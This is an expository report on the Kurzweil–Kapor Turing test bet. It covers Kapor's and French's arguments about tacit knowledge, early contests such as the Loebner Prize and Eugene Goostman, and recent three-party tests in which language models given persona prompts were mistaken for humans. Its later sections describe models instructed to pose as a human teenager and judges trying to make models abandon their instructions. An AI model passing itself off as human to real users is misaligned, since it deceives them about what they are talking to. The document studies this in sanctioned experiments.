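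In his 2024 book, Kurzweil keeps the forecast of 2029 and adds an argument about skeptics. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, estimated that machines were at least two decades from describing the content of an image. The following month, Google presented a system that could do it. Kurzweil argues that a goal looks uniquely human until a machine reaches it, and then people stop being impressed. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that something is far off, but it doesn't show that any particular goal is near.

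According to a review of the book in JD Supra (2024), a legal publication, Kurzweil also acknowledged that the language models of 2024 had limited memory for earlier parts of a conversation, lacked common sense, and had trouble with social nuances such as humor. He expected developers to overcome all three weaknesses by 2029. By then, he thought, a machine would far exceed people in most fields and would have to hide this from the judges.

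## Kapor's case that no machine will pass by 2029

Kapor thought the judges would catch the machine through what it doesn't know, while Kurzweil thought it would have to hide how much it knows. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor granted that we can imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on storing and recalling facts. He found it much harder to believe that a machine could combine ideas in new ways with the full range of human imagination.

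Kapor objected that people who make such estimates often underrate human beings, which makes computers look closer to us than they are. He did not say that creative computers are impossible. His warning is reasonable, but under the bet's terms the machine only has to compete with three human foils, not match everything people can do.

### What the machine has not lived through

Kapor's main argument rests on the differences between people and computers. People have bodies, which shape their existence in countless ways. They perceive their surroundings and act on them, which he thought contributes as much to experience as thinking does. Emotion limits what they can think. They are also conscious, can reflect on themselves, and can take part in something he called spiritual or transpersonal. In his view, a computer has none of this, so it cannot have the experiences that give people their memory,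 identity and agency. Kapor concluded that a smart judge would expose the computer by asking about such experiences.

People can talk convincingly about things that never happened to them, so Kapor needed a reason why a machine couldn't learn to do the same. His reason was tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that we have but cannot fully put into words. Most people can tell from a squeeze whether a peach is ripe, but few could write instructions that would let a beginner do it. Kapor therefore objected to Kurzweil's plan for a machine to learn by reading, because it would miss most of what people know about physical, perceptual and emotional life. He compared such a machine to an "idiot savant", an old term for a person with one extraordinary ability and severe limitations elsewhere, and thought a judge would recognize it just as easily.

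A program trained on text has never tasted a strawberry, but Kapor's argument also depends on whether text lacks the knowledge that comes from tasting one, and whether a judge can find that gap by typing questions.

### The mind as a computer

Kapor used the history of science to question treating the brain as a computer. He pointed out that scientists have always borrowed metaphors from the technology of their age, such as the heart as a pump and the brain as a telephone switchboard. These metaphors can help a science get started, but scientists have to drop them once they stretch too far. He predicted that scientists would eventually drop the computer metaphor too, and that it would not provide a basis for building machines with human-level intelligence.

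Borrowed metaphors sometimes turn out to be correct, as Kapor's own examples show. Nobody now explains the brain as a switchboard, but the heart is a pump.

This objection weakens Kurzweil's reasoning more than it supports Kapor's prediction. If the brain is not a computer, engineers may fail to build a mind by copying its algorithms. But to pass the test, a machine only has to produce messages that a person might have typed, and the judges never learn how it produced them. Language models weren't built by copying the brain, so doubts about that approach don't count against them.

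Kapor's historical argument has a similar limit. In the 1950s, programs that played checkers and proved geometry theorems led some researchers to expect intelligent machines, and he saw a pattern of excessive optimism from then on. That pattern was a good reason in 2002 to distrust confident dates, but it gave no reason to think the next method would fail as well.

### French's subcognitive questions

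Kapor let the judge decide what to ask. The cognitive scientist Robert French had already proposed specific questions, first in a conference paper, *Subcognitive Probing* (French, 1988), and then at greater length in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990). He agreed with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but thought nothing could pass unless it had experienced the world as people do. He considered it possible in theory to build a machine that had such experiences, like falling off a bicycle or smelling sewage, but assumed no computer would have them in the foreseeable future.

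French called a question "subcognitive" if its answer reveals something about unconscious thought. Over a lifetime, each of us builds a huge network of associations between concepts, some strong and some weak. We cannot inspect this network directly, but it influences how we respond.

His first example uses associative priming. Psychologists show people strings of letters and measure how long they take to decide whether each one is a word. People recognize "butter" significantly faster just after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog", because the first word has partly activated the second. A judge could run this task on a sample of people the day before the test and record their average times. The judge could then give the candidates the same task and identify the human as the one whose times come closer to those averages.

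To imitate these times, a machine would need information about how strongly each concept activates every other. In French's example of baking a cake, the associations between breaking eggs, mixing them with flour and opening the oven reflect the order in which people do these things. He thought it very implausible that anyone could program all these strengths in advance.

The priming test would be hard to use in the bet because it measures differences of fractions of a second, which typing time would obscure in a text chat. French expected a different objection, that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, so he offered a second set of questions that look ordinary.

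In these "rating games", the judge asks for scores from 0 to 10. How plausible is "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or of big air-filled bags for walking on water? How plausible is "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star? French invented these names, so the machine can't look them up. He explained people's reactions by the words the names call to mind. "Flugblogs" suggests "ugly", "thug", "blob" and "bog", which makes it a terrible name for a cereal. "Flugly" also suggests "ugly", but along with "snugly", "cuddly" and perhaps the Ugly Duckling, so it is rather sweet for a teddy bear.

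French also suggested questions that use real words, such as asking candidates to rate dry leaves as hiding places (he would give them about 4) or radios as musical instruments (3 or 4). The judge could also ask how funny a joke is or how beautiful a line of poetry is. Before the test, the judge asks a sample of people between fifty and one hundred such questions. The candidate whose answers are closer to the sample's averages is almost certainly the human.

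French saw no way to ban these questions. Any serious test of intelligence has to include analogies and judgments about categories, and the answers to those depend on the same associations. (He concluded that the test measures human intelligence and not intelligence in general, which is a separate complaint.)

*Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) extends the method to the body. One question asks candidates to press their palms together, fold down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, then try to separate the other fingertips one pair at a time. The ring fingers won't come apart. A person can find this out in seconds, but a machine would need to know a lot about the muscles of the hand. Another question asks what a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels most like: cold water on the head, a slap on the backside, a foot waking up after falling asleep, or a mouthful of cold soup. Everyone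 French asked chose the foot.

### How much experience gets into text

French and Kapor made a similar mistake about where a machine could get its answers. French mostly considered two sources, living a human life and being explicitly programmed with rules and associations. *Why I Think I Will Win* assumes that knowledge people never express "directly and explicitly" won't be found in books, but people also express knowledge indirectly. No dictionary defines dry leaves as a hiding place, as French correctly says, but children hide in leaves in stories and memoirs, and a program that reads enough of these can pick up the association although nobody set out to record it.

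Peter Turney, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, tried this before the bet began. *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) describes a simple program that measured associations by counting web pages in AltaVista, a search engine that covered about 350 million of them. It used a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

log₂ [ p(a and b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

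Here p(a) is the share of pages that contain word a, and p(a and b) is the share that contain both words. Suppose one word appears on 1% of pages and another on 2%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together on 0.02% of pages and score zero. If they appear together on 0.16%, the ratio is 8 and the score is 3.

To compare several options with the same word, the program only has to calculate how often that word turns up near each option. It correctly answered 59 of 80 synonym questions (74%) from an English exam. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%.

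Turney then tested the program on French's questions. He translated them into searches himself, assuming that the machine could already reason and lacked only human associations. To avoid adjusting the method until it worked, he allowed himself one attempt per question and decided in advance how to convert the results to a ten-point scale. For "Flugly" he counted pages with a capitalized word beginning "Flu" near "actress", "accountant" or "bear". The accountant comes from French's question about a film with the comedian W. C. Fields.

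| "Flugly" as a name for | French's opinion | Matching pages | Program's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glamorous Hollywood actress | Awful | 1 of 12,216 | 1 |
| An accountant in a W. C. Fields movie | Good | 4 of 21,682 | 2 |
| A child's teddy bear | Perfectly appropriate | 421 of 508,833 | 10 |

The order matches French's, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The conversion always gives the lowest option a 1 and the highest a 10, and the actress result is based on a single page. The program looked only at the first three letters of the name, so many of the teddy bears it found were probably called Fluffy. It would also have given "Flugblogs" the same ratings as "Flugly". French chose those two names because people react to them so differently, so a judge who asked a few more questions would have exposed the program.

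Still, Turney was right that human associations leave traces in what people write, and that a machine can use those traces without having lived. Language models use them much better than a count of neighboring words does, because they learn from the whole context in which a word appears. They also usually break an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces, which gives them some information about a word like "Flugly".

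Even the Coca-Cola question looks answerable from text. People describe both fizzy drinks and a foot that has been asleep as prickling or tingling, but not cold soup. The finger exercise is an old party trick, and French's article gives the answer. A judge who wants to identify a language model by testing its tacit knowledge therefore needs new questions, preferably about sensations that people rarely describe.

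Only an experiment can settle how closely current models match people on new questions. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a test of how well models and people handle slang, invented words and phrases that break the usual rules of language, and describes earlier research on models' linguistic creativity as scarce. The test is close to French's game, but a model could understand a new word perfectly and still misjudge whether it suits a teddy bear. A direct test of French's claim would give people and a model the same unpublished rating questions and check whether the model's ratings differ from people's more than people's ratings differ from one another.

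### What the judge has to know

That comparison matters because French's method has a flaw, at least in its 1990 form. He told the judge to pick the candidate whose answers were closest to the average, but individual people's answers vary around that average. Suppose people's ratings typically differ from it by 2 points on each question. Over a hundred questions, a machine that has learned the averages and misses them by only 1 point will almost certainly be closer than the human foil, so the judge would pick the machine.

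French improved on this in 2000 by having the judge record the whole distribution of answers, which he called the "human subcognitive profile". A judge who knows how much people vary could become suspicious of a candidate whose answers are too typical. The machine could vary its answers, but random variation might not be enough. Someone who hates camping will probably give low scores both to burning pine needles and to pine boughs as mattresses, and a machine would have to imitate such patterns.

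The judge must also know how people answer, which is why French wanted a poll before the test. The bet's rules don't mention one, but the three foils provide a partial substitute. A judge has time to ask all four candidates the same fifty questions and see whose answers differ from the rest, but three people are a small sample. French admitted that intelligent people from other cultures or with disabilities would fail his test. If one foil grew up abroad, the judge might mistake her for the machine and rank her low, which would make it easier for the real machine to pass.

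French avoided part of this problem by assuming that the judge, the candidates and the people in the poll all share a culture. In the bet, the machine could claim a foreign childhood to explain its strange ratings, unless the committee forbids this.

Finally, the judge has to think of such questions. Most people testing whether someone is human would ask about their childhood or their feelings, and in controlled tests of language models, questions about human experience have helped judges little. This weakens Kapor's argument more than French's, because Kapor expected a smart judge to find the gap in conversation, while French proposed a prepared list and a statistical comparison. A committee that wanted to give Kapor's argument its best chance would choose judges who know French's work and let them prepare.

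### If a machine passes anyway

Kapor did not write what he would conclude if he lost, though his argument has implications for that case. He congratulated Kurzweil on his vision and passion "regardless of who wins or loses the bet", and looked forward to comparing notes with him in 2029.

If a machine without human experience passes in front of smart judges who are determined to expose it, Kapor was wrong that no such machine could. He couldn't defend his argument by pointing out that the machine has never had a body, because that was one of his premises. The more certain we are that the machine has no experience, the more clearly its success refutes him. If it passed only in front of careless judges, he would lose the bet, but this part of his argument could still be right, because his claim was about smart ones. French's claim could still be true even if a machine passed in front of good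 judges, since he held that a large enough set of questions would always expose the machine, and the judges might have asked too few.

In every case, Kapor's premise that the machine lacks experience could still be true. A woman born without a sense of smell has heard people talk about smells all her life, so she knows that fresh bread smells good, that burning rubber smells bad, and that the smell of a hospital corridor makes some people anxious. She could answer most of French's questions about smells as other people do, and a judge might talk to her for two hours without noticing that she has never smelled anything. If a machine can do the same for the rest of human life, Kapor will have been right that it lacks experience but wrong to expect that a judge could discover this by asking questions.

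## Contests before large language models

Kapor expected a smart judge to expose the machine by asking questions. When he made the bet, an annual contest of this kind had been running for eleven years. Organizers of such contests had to decide how long the judges would talk, who they would be, what they could ask, and how well a machine had to do, because Turing had left these questions open. Some organizers took their pass mark from a forecast in Turing's paper, although he had not proposed it as a pass mark.

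### Turing's forecast and the 30% mark

Turing predicted that in about the year 2000, average judges would be right at most 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning, given computers that could store about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes). The 30% pass mark comes from this prediction, because those judges would be wrong at least 30% of the time.

Turing's percentage was a forecast of what machines would achieve by some date, not a definition of success, and his description of the game doesn't include it. Similarly, a doctor who predicts that a drug will cure 30% of patients by 2050 isn't claiming that such a drug would have defeated the disease. Turing presented the forecast as one of his own beliefs, and defended conjectures in science as long as nobody confuses them with proved facts.

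In a three-party test, 30% is also a low standard. Suppose a judge recognizes the machine with certainty in 40 games out of 100 and tosses a coin in the other 60. She will be right in about 70 games, as in Turing's forecast, so a machine can reach the 30% mark even when the judge is certain which player it is in 40% of games.

Turing's forecast is easy to misread. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) described it as a prediction that computers would pass the test "at a reasonably sophisticated level", although he later became a prominent critic of the best-known use of the 30% mark.

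### ELIZA and PARRY

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed the program ELIZA in 1965. It looked for trigger words in what the user typed and gave a prepared reply or returned the user's statement with the pronouns changed. If someone typed "I am unhappy with my job", such a program could answer "Why are you unhappy with your job?" without any information about jobs or unhappiness.

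Weizenbaum was surprised by how readily people credited ELIZA with understanding, a tendency now often called the ELIZA effect. Shieber connects it with our sensitivity to patterns, which helps us learn and communicate but also lets us see ships in clouds and find meaning in horoscopes. A vague reply can seem perceptive because the reader connects it to the conversation. This makes ELIZA a useful control in recent experiments, since judges who often take it for a person are probably not examining the candidates closely.

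Kenneth Colby's program PARRY, which imitated a patient with paranoia, was perhaps the first to be tested in a controlled experiment modeled on Turing's game. In 1972 Colby and his colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients. The psychiatrists did no better than chance at picking out the program.

These judges were experts, but their expertise was much less useful because the program simulated a patient with paranoia. People with paranoia often give unresponsive answers or suddenly change the subject, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum parodied the result by announcing a model of an autistic child that never responded, so it ran on a typewriter with no computer attached.

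### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, who manufactured theater equipment in New York, had once hoped to build an intelligent program. In *Why a Loebner Prize*, he recalled realizing that even if he succeeded, he would have nowhere to prove that the program could pass the Turing test. He therefore set up an annual contest, first held at Boston's Computer Museum on November 8, 1991.

The prize committee, which included Weizenbaum, thought no program had the slightest chance in Turing's unrestricted game, so it made the game easier. Each candidate discussed a single topic, and the judges had to stay on it and talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited the ten judges and the human foils through a newspaper advertisement, and chose people with no special expertise in computer science.

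Judges were supposed to spend about fifteen minutes with each of ten candidates (six programs and four people). Equipment failures removed two of the people, and the press's deadlines cut the conversations to about seven minutes. In the excerpts Shieber prints, the winning program takes a minute or more to answer each message, so a judge could not have asked it many questions.

Each judge ranked the eight remaining candidates from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. On average, the judges ranked both people above all six programs, but five of the ten judges put the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side of the line. The other five programs together fooled a judge only three times.

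Weintraub's program thus easily exceeded the 30% mark, but it would probably have failed anything like the bet's rank test. The instructions also inflated its score slightly. The judges knew that at least two candidates were people, and after the equipment failures exactly two were, so a judge who mistook one of them for a machine had to call a program human to reach two. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who answered questions about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much.

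Weintraub had also chosen his topic cleverly. Other programs discussed Burgundy wines or dry martinis, but his offered "whimsical conversation", which is more a style than a topic, so irrelevant replies could pass as whimsy. Shieber, who served as a referee, asked Weintraub how he would expose the program. Weintraub suggested first typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times, but both methods broke the rule against trickery.

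The organizers changed the format many times. In 1995 they dropped the restriction on topics, which removed the easiest way to hide a program's ignorance. Judges had five minutes per candidate in 2003. From 2004 to 2007, they had at least twenty minutes for each pair of one program and one person. This fell to five minutes per pair in 2008 and 2009, or about two and a half minutes per candidate, and rose to twenty-five minutes per pair from 2010.

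Each year the best program in Loebner's contest received a few thousand dollars, however badly it did. Loebner also offered $25,000 for a program that judges could not distinguish from a person in text, and $100,000 for one that could also handle sound and images. He explained the second condition in an email to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, *Re: Turing Test question* (Loebner, 2001), writing that Turing had intended a more general test than people recognized. Loebner added that he would have liked to require robotics too. His reading of Turing's intention is hard to reconcile with Turing's paper, which limits the game to text in order to exclude physical abilities.

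No program won either of the large prizes. Elbot, the 2008 winner, fooled three of twelve judges, and two other finalists fooled one each. Weintraub won four of the first five contests, and Steve Worswick's program Mitsuku won five times between 2013 and 2019. The last contest, in 2019, had no human foils, and members of the public chatted with programs they knew to be programs.

### Shieber's criticism and Loebner's reply

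Shieber argued that the 1991 contest did not serve the purpose of Turing's test. Turing chose open conversation because a judge can use it to test almost any human ability. If a program passes only because the rules keep judges from testing its abilities, its success is not evidence of intelligence.

He also thought the restrictions were incoherent. The referees had tried to define natural conversation as what you might say to a stranger on a plane. If the topic was Washington, you could ask whether the city has a zoo, but not whether it is bigger than a breadbox. It was less clear whether you could ask about marmosets in the zoo, since that might count as a question about marmosets rather than Washington. During the contest, a judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees could not easily decide whether the question was still about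 Shakespeare.

Limiting a conversation to one subject doesn't necessarily make it simpler for a program. Shieber distinguishes a subject, such as finance, from a task, such as withdrawing money from an account. A machine can handle a withdrawal without being able to discuss finance. But a program needs most of the same abilities to converse naturally about wine as it would for any other conversation.

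Shieber's other main objection was that the Loebner Prize came too early. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight, established in 1959 and won in 1977, had worked well because engineers already understood the necessary science and needed a reason to apply it. Shieber then imagined a flight prize founded in 1492 and awarded every year. The first winner puts springs on his shoes. With only a year until the next contest, everyone else builds bigger springs, and after twenty-five years the organizers conclude that nobody has made progress in flight. Robert Epstein, who organized the 1991 contest, had likewise said that it showed little progress since ELIZA. Shieber proposed rewarding particular discoveries in basic research instead.

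Loebner replied that he had mainly wanted to develop the test itself, which philosophers had discussed for decades but nobody had formally tried. He wasn't worried that early winners were primitive, because their weakness would encourage others to enter. He insisted on an annual prize so that people could pursue long-term ideas knowing there would be another contest. He answered the comparison to flying with springs by recalling Mozart's complaint about a painful coach journey to Vienna, and argued that a serious early attempt to fly that way might at least have produced better coaches.

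Shieber was right about how progress would come. The language models that now do well in Turing tests came from general research on learning from text, not from attempts to win the prize. But Loebner had a point that contests could help develop the test. His showed that people can fail to seem human, that a persona can excuse a program's mistakes, and that a program can fool half the judges and still rank below every person. Kurzweil and Kapor had to deal with the same problems in their rules.

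### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London to mark the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. According to the university's *Computer or human* (2014), judges would hold five-minute conversations on a split screen with five programs. The tests were three-party, and thirty judges and five programs made 150 pairs.

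The most successful program was Eugene Goostman, by Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa who wrote English as a second language. His age excused gaps in his knowledge, his nationality excused strange grammar, and his cheekiness excused changes of subject. Conversation was officially unrestricted, but the persona partly protected the program, as the choice of whimsy as a topic had protected Weintraub's.

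Eugene fooled 10 of the 30 judges, or 33%. Kevin Warwick, the professor of cybernetics who organized the event, announced that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time. He acknowledged that others had made similar claims, but said that his event had included independent verification, unrestricted conversation and more simultaneous comparisons than any before it. The university's announcement, which Phys.org published as *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), called the chatbot a supercomputer. The science writer Simon Singh reported in *University of Reading stands by its appalling Turing Test press release* that the university defended the announcement when he challenged it.

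The claim depends on the 30% mark. Knight Science Journalism, a site at MIT that reviews science reporting, pointed out that a program could pass by this standard even if more than two-thirds of the judges thought it was a computer. Eugene's result came close to this, since judges picked it as the human 10 times out of 30. Judges who guessed would have picked it about 15 times, which suggests that they could tell the difference to some extent.

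Even the count of 10 fooled judges may be too high. In *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah count a judge as fooled if the judge could not say for certain which candidate was the machine. A judge who suspected Eugene but remained unsure could therefore be among the 10.

The sample was also small. A program that can fool only a quarter of all judges still has about a one-in-five chance of fooling at least 10 out of 30. Eugene had missed the mark at a similar contest in 2012, when it convinced just over 29% of the judges. On a panel of 30, that is little more than one vote short of 10.

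The result is more relevant to Turing's forecast than to his test. If we take the score at face value, a program reached the predicted level about fourteen years late. It used a persona that lowered the judges' expectations, a tactic Turing neither mentioned nor ruled out. In Coventry University's *Turing Test transcripts reveal how chatbot Eugene duped the judges*, Warwick attributed the deception partly to light-hearted, idiosyncratic replies and humanlike errors.

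### Why Kurzweil did not claim the bet

People from around the world wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning, and he answered that this was premature. He couldn't have won yet, because nobody had convened a session under the rules of the bet, but he also argued that Eugene didn't deserve to pass.

Besides objecting to the persona, Kurzweil thought five minutes gave a program a high chance of fooling naive judges. He had also talked to Eugene and was not impressed. The program did not keep track of the conversation, repeated itself word for word and often gave irrelevant answers. When he asked how many marbles he would have after adding two to a bowl of two, it replied that there were "not too many" but that it had forgotten the exact number. Later it gave the same answer about three boxes of marbles. After he told it that he lived in the capital of the United States, it complained twice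 that he hadn't told it where he lived.

Kurzweil knew that he was talking to a program, so this was not a blind test. But his ten messages show how easily a judge could have exposed it. A judge needed no knowledge of programming to ask some simple arithmetic questions and check whether Eugene remembered what Kurzweil had typed. A program with these weaknesses would have had little chance in a two-hour interview.

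In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil had predicted a period of early claims that a machine had passed the test, and said that knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk them. He also expected that machines would be able to pass long before most people agreed that one had.

The bet avoids the short conversations he objected to by requiring two-hour interviews, but the committee could still choose naive judges. The table compares the formats. The number of candidates is how many each judge compares with one another.

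| Test | Length | Judges | Human foils | Candidates | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast for about 2000 | 5 minutes of questioning | "Average" judges, number not given | 1 | 2 | None; he expected judges to be right at most 70% of the time |
| Loebner Prize, 1991 | About 7 minutes per candidate | 10 members of the public without computing expertise | 2 | 8 | None; the program with the best average rank won |
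| Loebner Prize, 2010–2018 | 25 minutes per pair | A small panel, such as 4 in 2014 | 1 in each pair | 2 at a time | None for the annual prize; indistinguishable from a person for the large prizes |
| Royal Society, 2014 | 5 minutes per pair | 30, including some specialists | 1 in each pair | 2 at a time | 30% of judges fooled, according to the organizers |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2 hours per candidate | 3, chosen by the committee | 3 | 4 | At least 2 judges call the computer human, and its median rank equals or beats that of at least 2 foils |

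## What controlled tests of language models have found

*Who are you?* (2026) reports results from Human or Not, a two-party test from 2023 in which more than 1.5 million people took part in two-minute online chats. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against a language model. In a two-party test by Jones and Bergen, judges called OpenAI's GPT-4 model human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, and called real people human in 66%.

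GPT-4 did worse than real people, even though half the judges accepted it as human. In a later two-party test, judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games and the newer GPT-4o in 77%, but some of this could be due to trusting judges, as in any two-party test. Language models did much worse in the first three-party tests. Jones and Bergen note that judges in those tests correctly identified older models more than 90% of the time.

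### The design of the three-party tests

Jones and Bergen, both cognitive scientists, ran two three-party tests with games of up to five minutes. They preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. The first test used 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, with an average age of 21. The second repeated it with 158 people, with an average age of 39, from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most participants played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a human foil.

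Judges saw both conversations on a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app. Players took turns, could write at most 300 characters per message and could not paste text. When the time ran out, or earlier if they were ready, judges chose which candidate they thought was human, said how confident they were and gave a reason. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, about four of them from the judge.

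Instant replies would have revealed the machine, so the researchers delayed its messages. According to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, the program waited one second, plus about 0.3 seconds for each character of its reply and 0.03 seconds for each character of the message it was answering, plus a random pause. A 30-character reply to a 50-character question therefore took about 11.5 seconds plus the random pause.

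The main candidates were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which had done best in an exploratory study of seven models. Each played with two prompts. The no-persona prompt told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also included the rules, a description of the screen and news too recent for the model to have learned in training.

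The persona prompt added a character for the model to play: a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture. It told the model not to try very hard to seem human and not to pretend to know much about the world. The model was to keep most replies under five words, use some slang, and leave out apostrophes in contractions and periods at the ends of sentences.

For comparison, the researchers included GPT-4o without a persona and the 1960s program ELIZA. Each judge was supposed to have one conversation with GPT-4.5 using the persona, one with LLaMa using the persona, one with either of those models without it, and one with either GPT-4o or ELIZA.

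### Win rates in 5 and 15 minutes

The table gives each machine's win rate, with the number of games for each group.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% of 107 | 76% of 147 | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% of 150 |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 | 56% | 56% of 151 |
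| LLaMa, no persona | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 | 23% | 17% of 95 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 | 21% | – |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without the prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, a far less capable program.

The students were better judges than the online workers against all six machines. Jones and Bergen suggest that this was because the students had more in common with the humans in their games and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. But even the students mistook GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human, over a fellow student, in 69% of games.

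To check whether five minutes was too short, the researchers ran a third preregistered test with 205 online workers and 396 games, all of which lasted the full 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Its win rate was 59%, well below GPT-4.5's 76% among online workers, but we can't tell whether the extra time or the change of model caused the drop.

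### The problem of showing no difference

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges do no better than chance at finding the human. This is hard to prove, because a statistical test can show that judges probably did better than chance, but when it doesn't, the study may just have been too small. Suppose judges can tell a certain machine from a human 60% of the time. In a study of 20 games they would typically be right in 12, and judges who guessed would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. The researcher would find no significant difference and might conclude that the machine had passed.

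Some of the results have this weakness. Among online workers, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 games and lost 44, which is not significantly below 50%, so it met the criterion in that group. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of its 108 games among students. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true win rates that fit the data) runs from about 36% to 55%, so the students' true rate of identifying the human could be as high as about 64%. The researchers halved their p-values to make their test more sensitive, but this helps only a little when there are few games.

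A better method is an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance what range of win rates around 50% counts as equal, such as 40% to 60%, and the machine passes only if the data rule out win rates outside that range. The main text of the paper reports no such test, and LLaMa's result among students would fail one that used this range.

Jones and Bergen deal with the problem in two other ways. The first is the comparison with ELIZA, which won only 23% of its games. That is significantly below chance in both groups, so the judges were not simply guessing. Some judges picked ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI, so its wins were not all due to carelessness. However, ELIZA's low score shows only that the judges could catch a crude program. GPT-4o's score of 21% is more reassuring because GPT-4o is a large language model, and judges from the same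 two groups still found the human in almost four out of five of its games.

The second is to look for win rates above 50%, which avoids having to prove that there is no difference between the machine and the human foils. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254 games. If every judge had tossed a coin, a result this high would occur less than once in a billion such experiments. The evidence for GPT-5 is much weaker, because its 59% win rate is only borderline significant after correcting for testing two models.

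A win rate of 73% is also too far above chance to count as a failure to tell the machine from the person. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one of two real people could win most games against the other. Their reply works as a defense of calling the result a pass, but it assumes that the machine behaved differently from the people. The problem hardly matters for the bet, because the rank test rewards a computer that seems more human than the foils.

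### What the judges asked and what they missed

The researchers had GPT-4o sort the conversations by the judge's strategy, and a game could fall into several categories. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the other player's day or job. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences. They asked whether the other player was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined they would, in only 12%.

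Judges were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried to make the model abandon its instructions, although few did either. These tactics may have given the models unfamiliar input, or the people who thought of them may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather and about human experience were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, which puts a judge who follows Kapor's advice at a disadvantage.

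When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style (27%), such as typos or informal wording, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Verdicts were more accurate when judges relied on how directly a candidate handled questions, or on a candidate not knowing something that an AI would know. Judges who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently more accurate. A chart in the earlier version of Jones and Bergen's paper shows that confident judges were more likely to be right against ELIZA and GPT-4o, but more likely to be wrong against GPT-4.5 with the persona.

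The conversations contained clues that the human judges missed. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games to automatic judges. The original human judges had been right in 55% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects machine-written text, was right in 89%, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%. The persona prompt reduced Claude's accuracy from 96% to 59% and the human judges' from 69% to 40%, but hardly affected GPTZero's, which relies on statistical patterns in the wording. The automatic judges are newer than the models they were judging and may have been trained on text by those models, so they might be less accurate with the latest models.

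Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two reasons why a judge might fail to identify the machine. Its text may contain no usable difference from human text, or the judge may not notice the difference. They showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. People found GPT-5 harder to identify than GPT-4, though they still did better than chance. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy.

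These were single answers rather than conversations, but both studies suggest that the machines' success depends on what people notice.

### The case for persona prompts

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did well in both groups only with a persona, which raises the question of whether the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs some programming or instructions. ELIZA's replies also come from rules a person wrote, and a language model without any prompt would fail simply because its replies would reveal that it is an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave this way without a prompt, and it would be strange if that changed the verdict.

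This is a good argument for counting the results as passes, and the rules of the bet also let the computer play a character. But the prompt included guidance on seeming human that the models apparently could not come up with themselves. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out how to do so.

Jones and Bergen also argue that a model can't win through superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person it competes with. This argument is weaker, because if judges decide mainly by style, a trick may be enough to beat a person who writes in complete sentences. The persona also shares some advantages with Eugene Goostman's, since a teenager who answers in five words and knows little has few chances to make a revealing mistake. The human foils weren't given a persona,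 and the researchers acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old.

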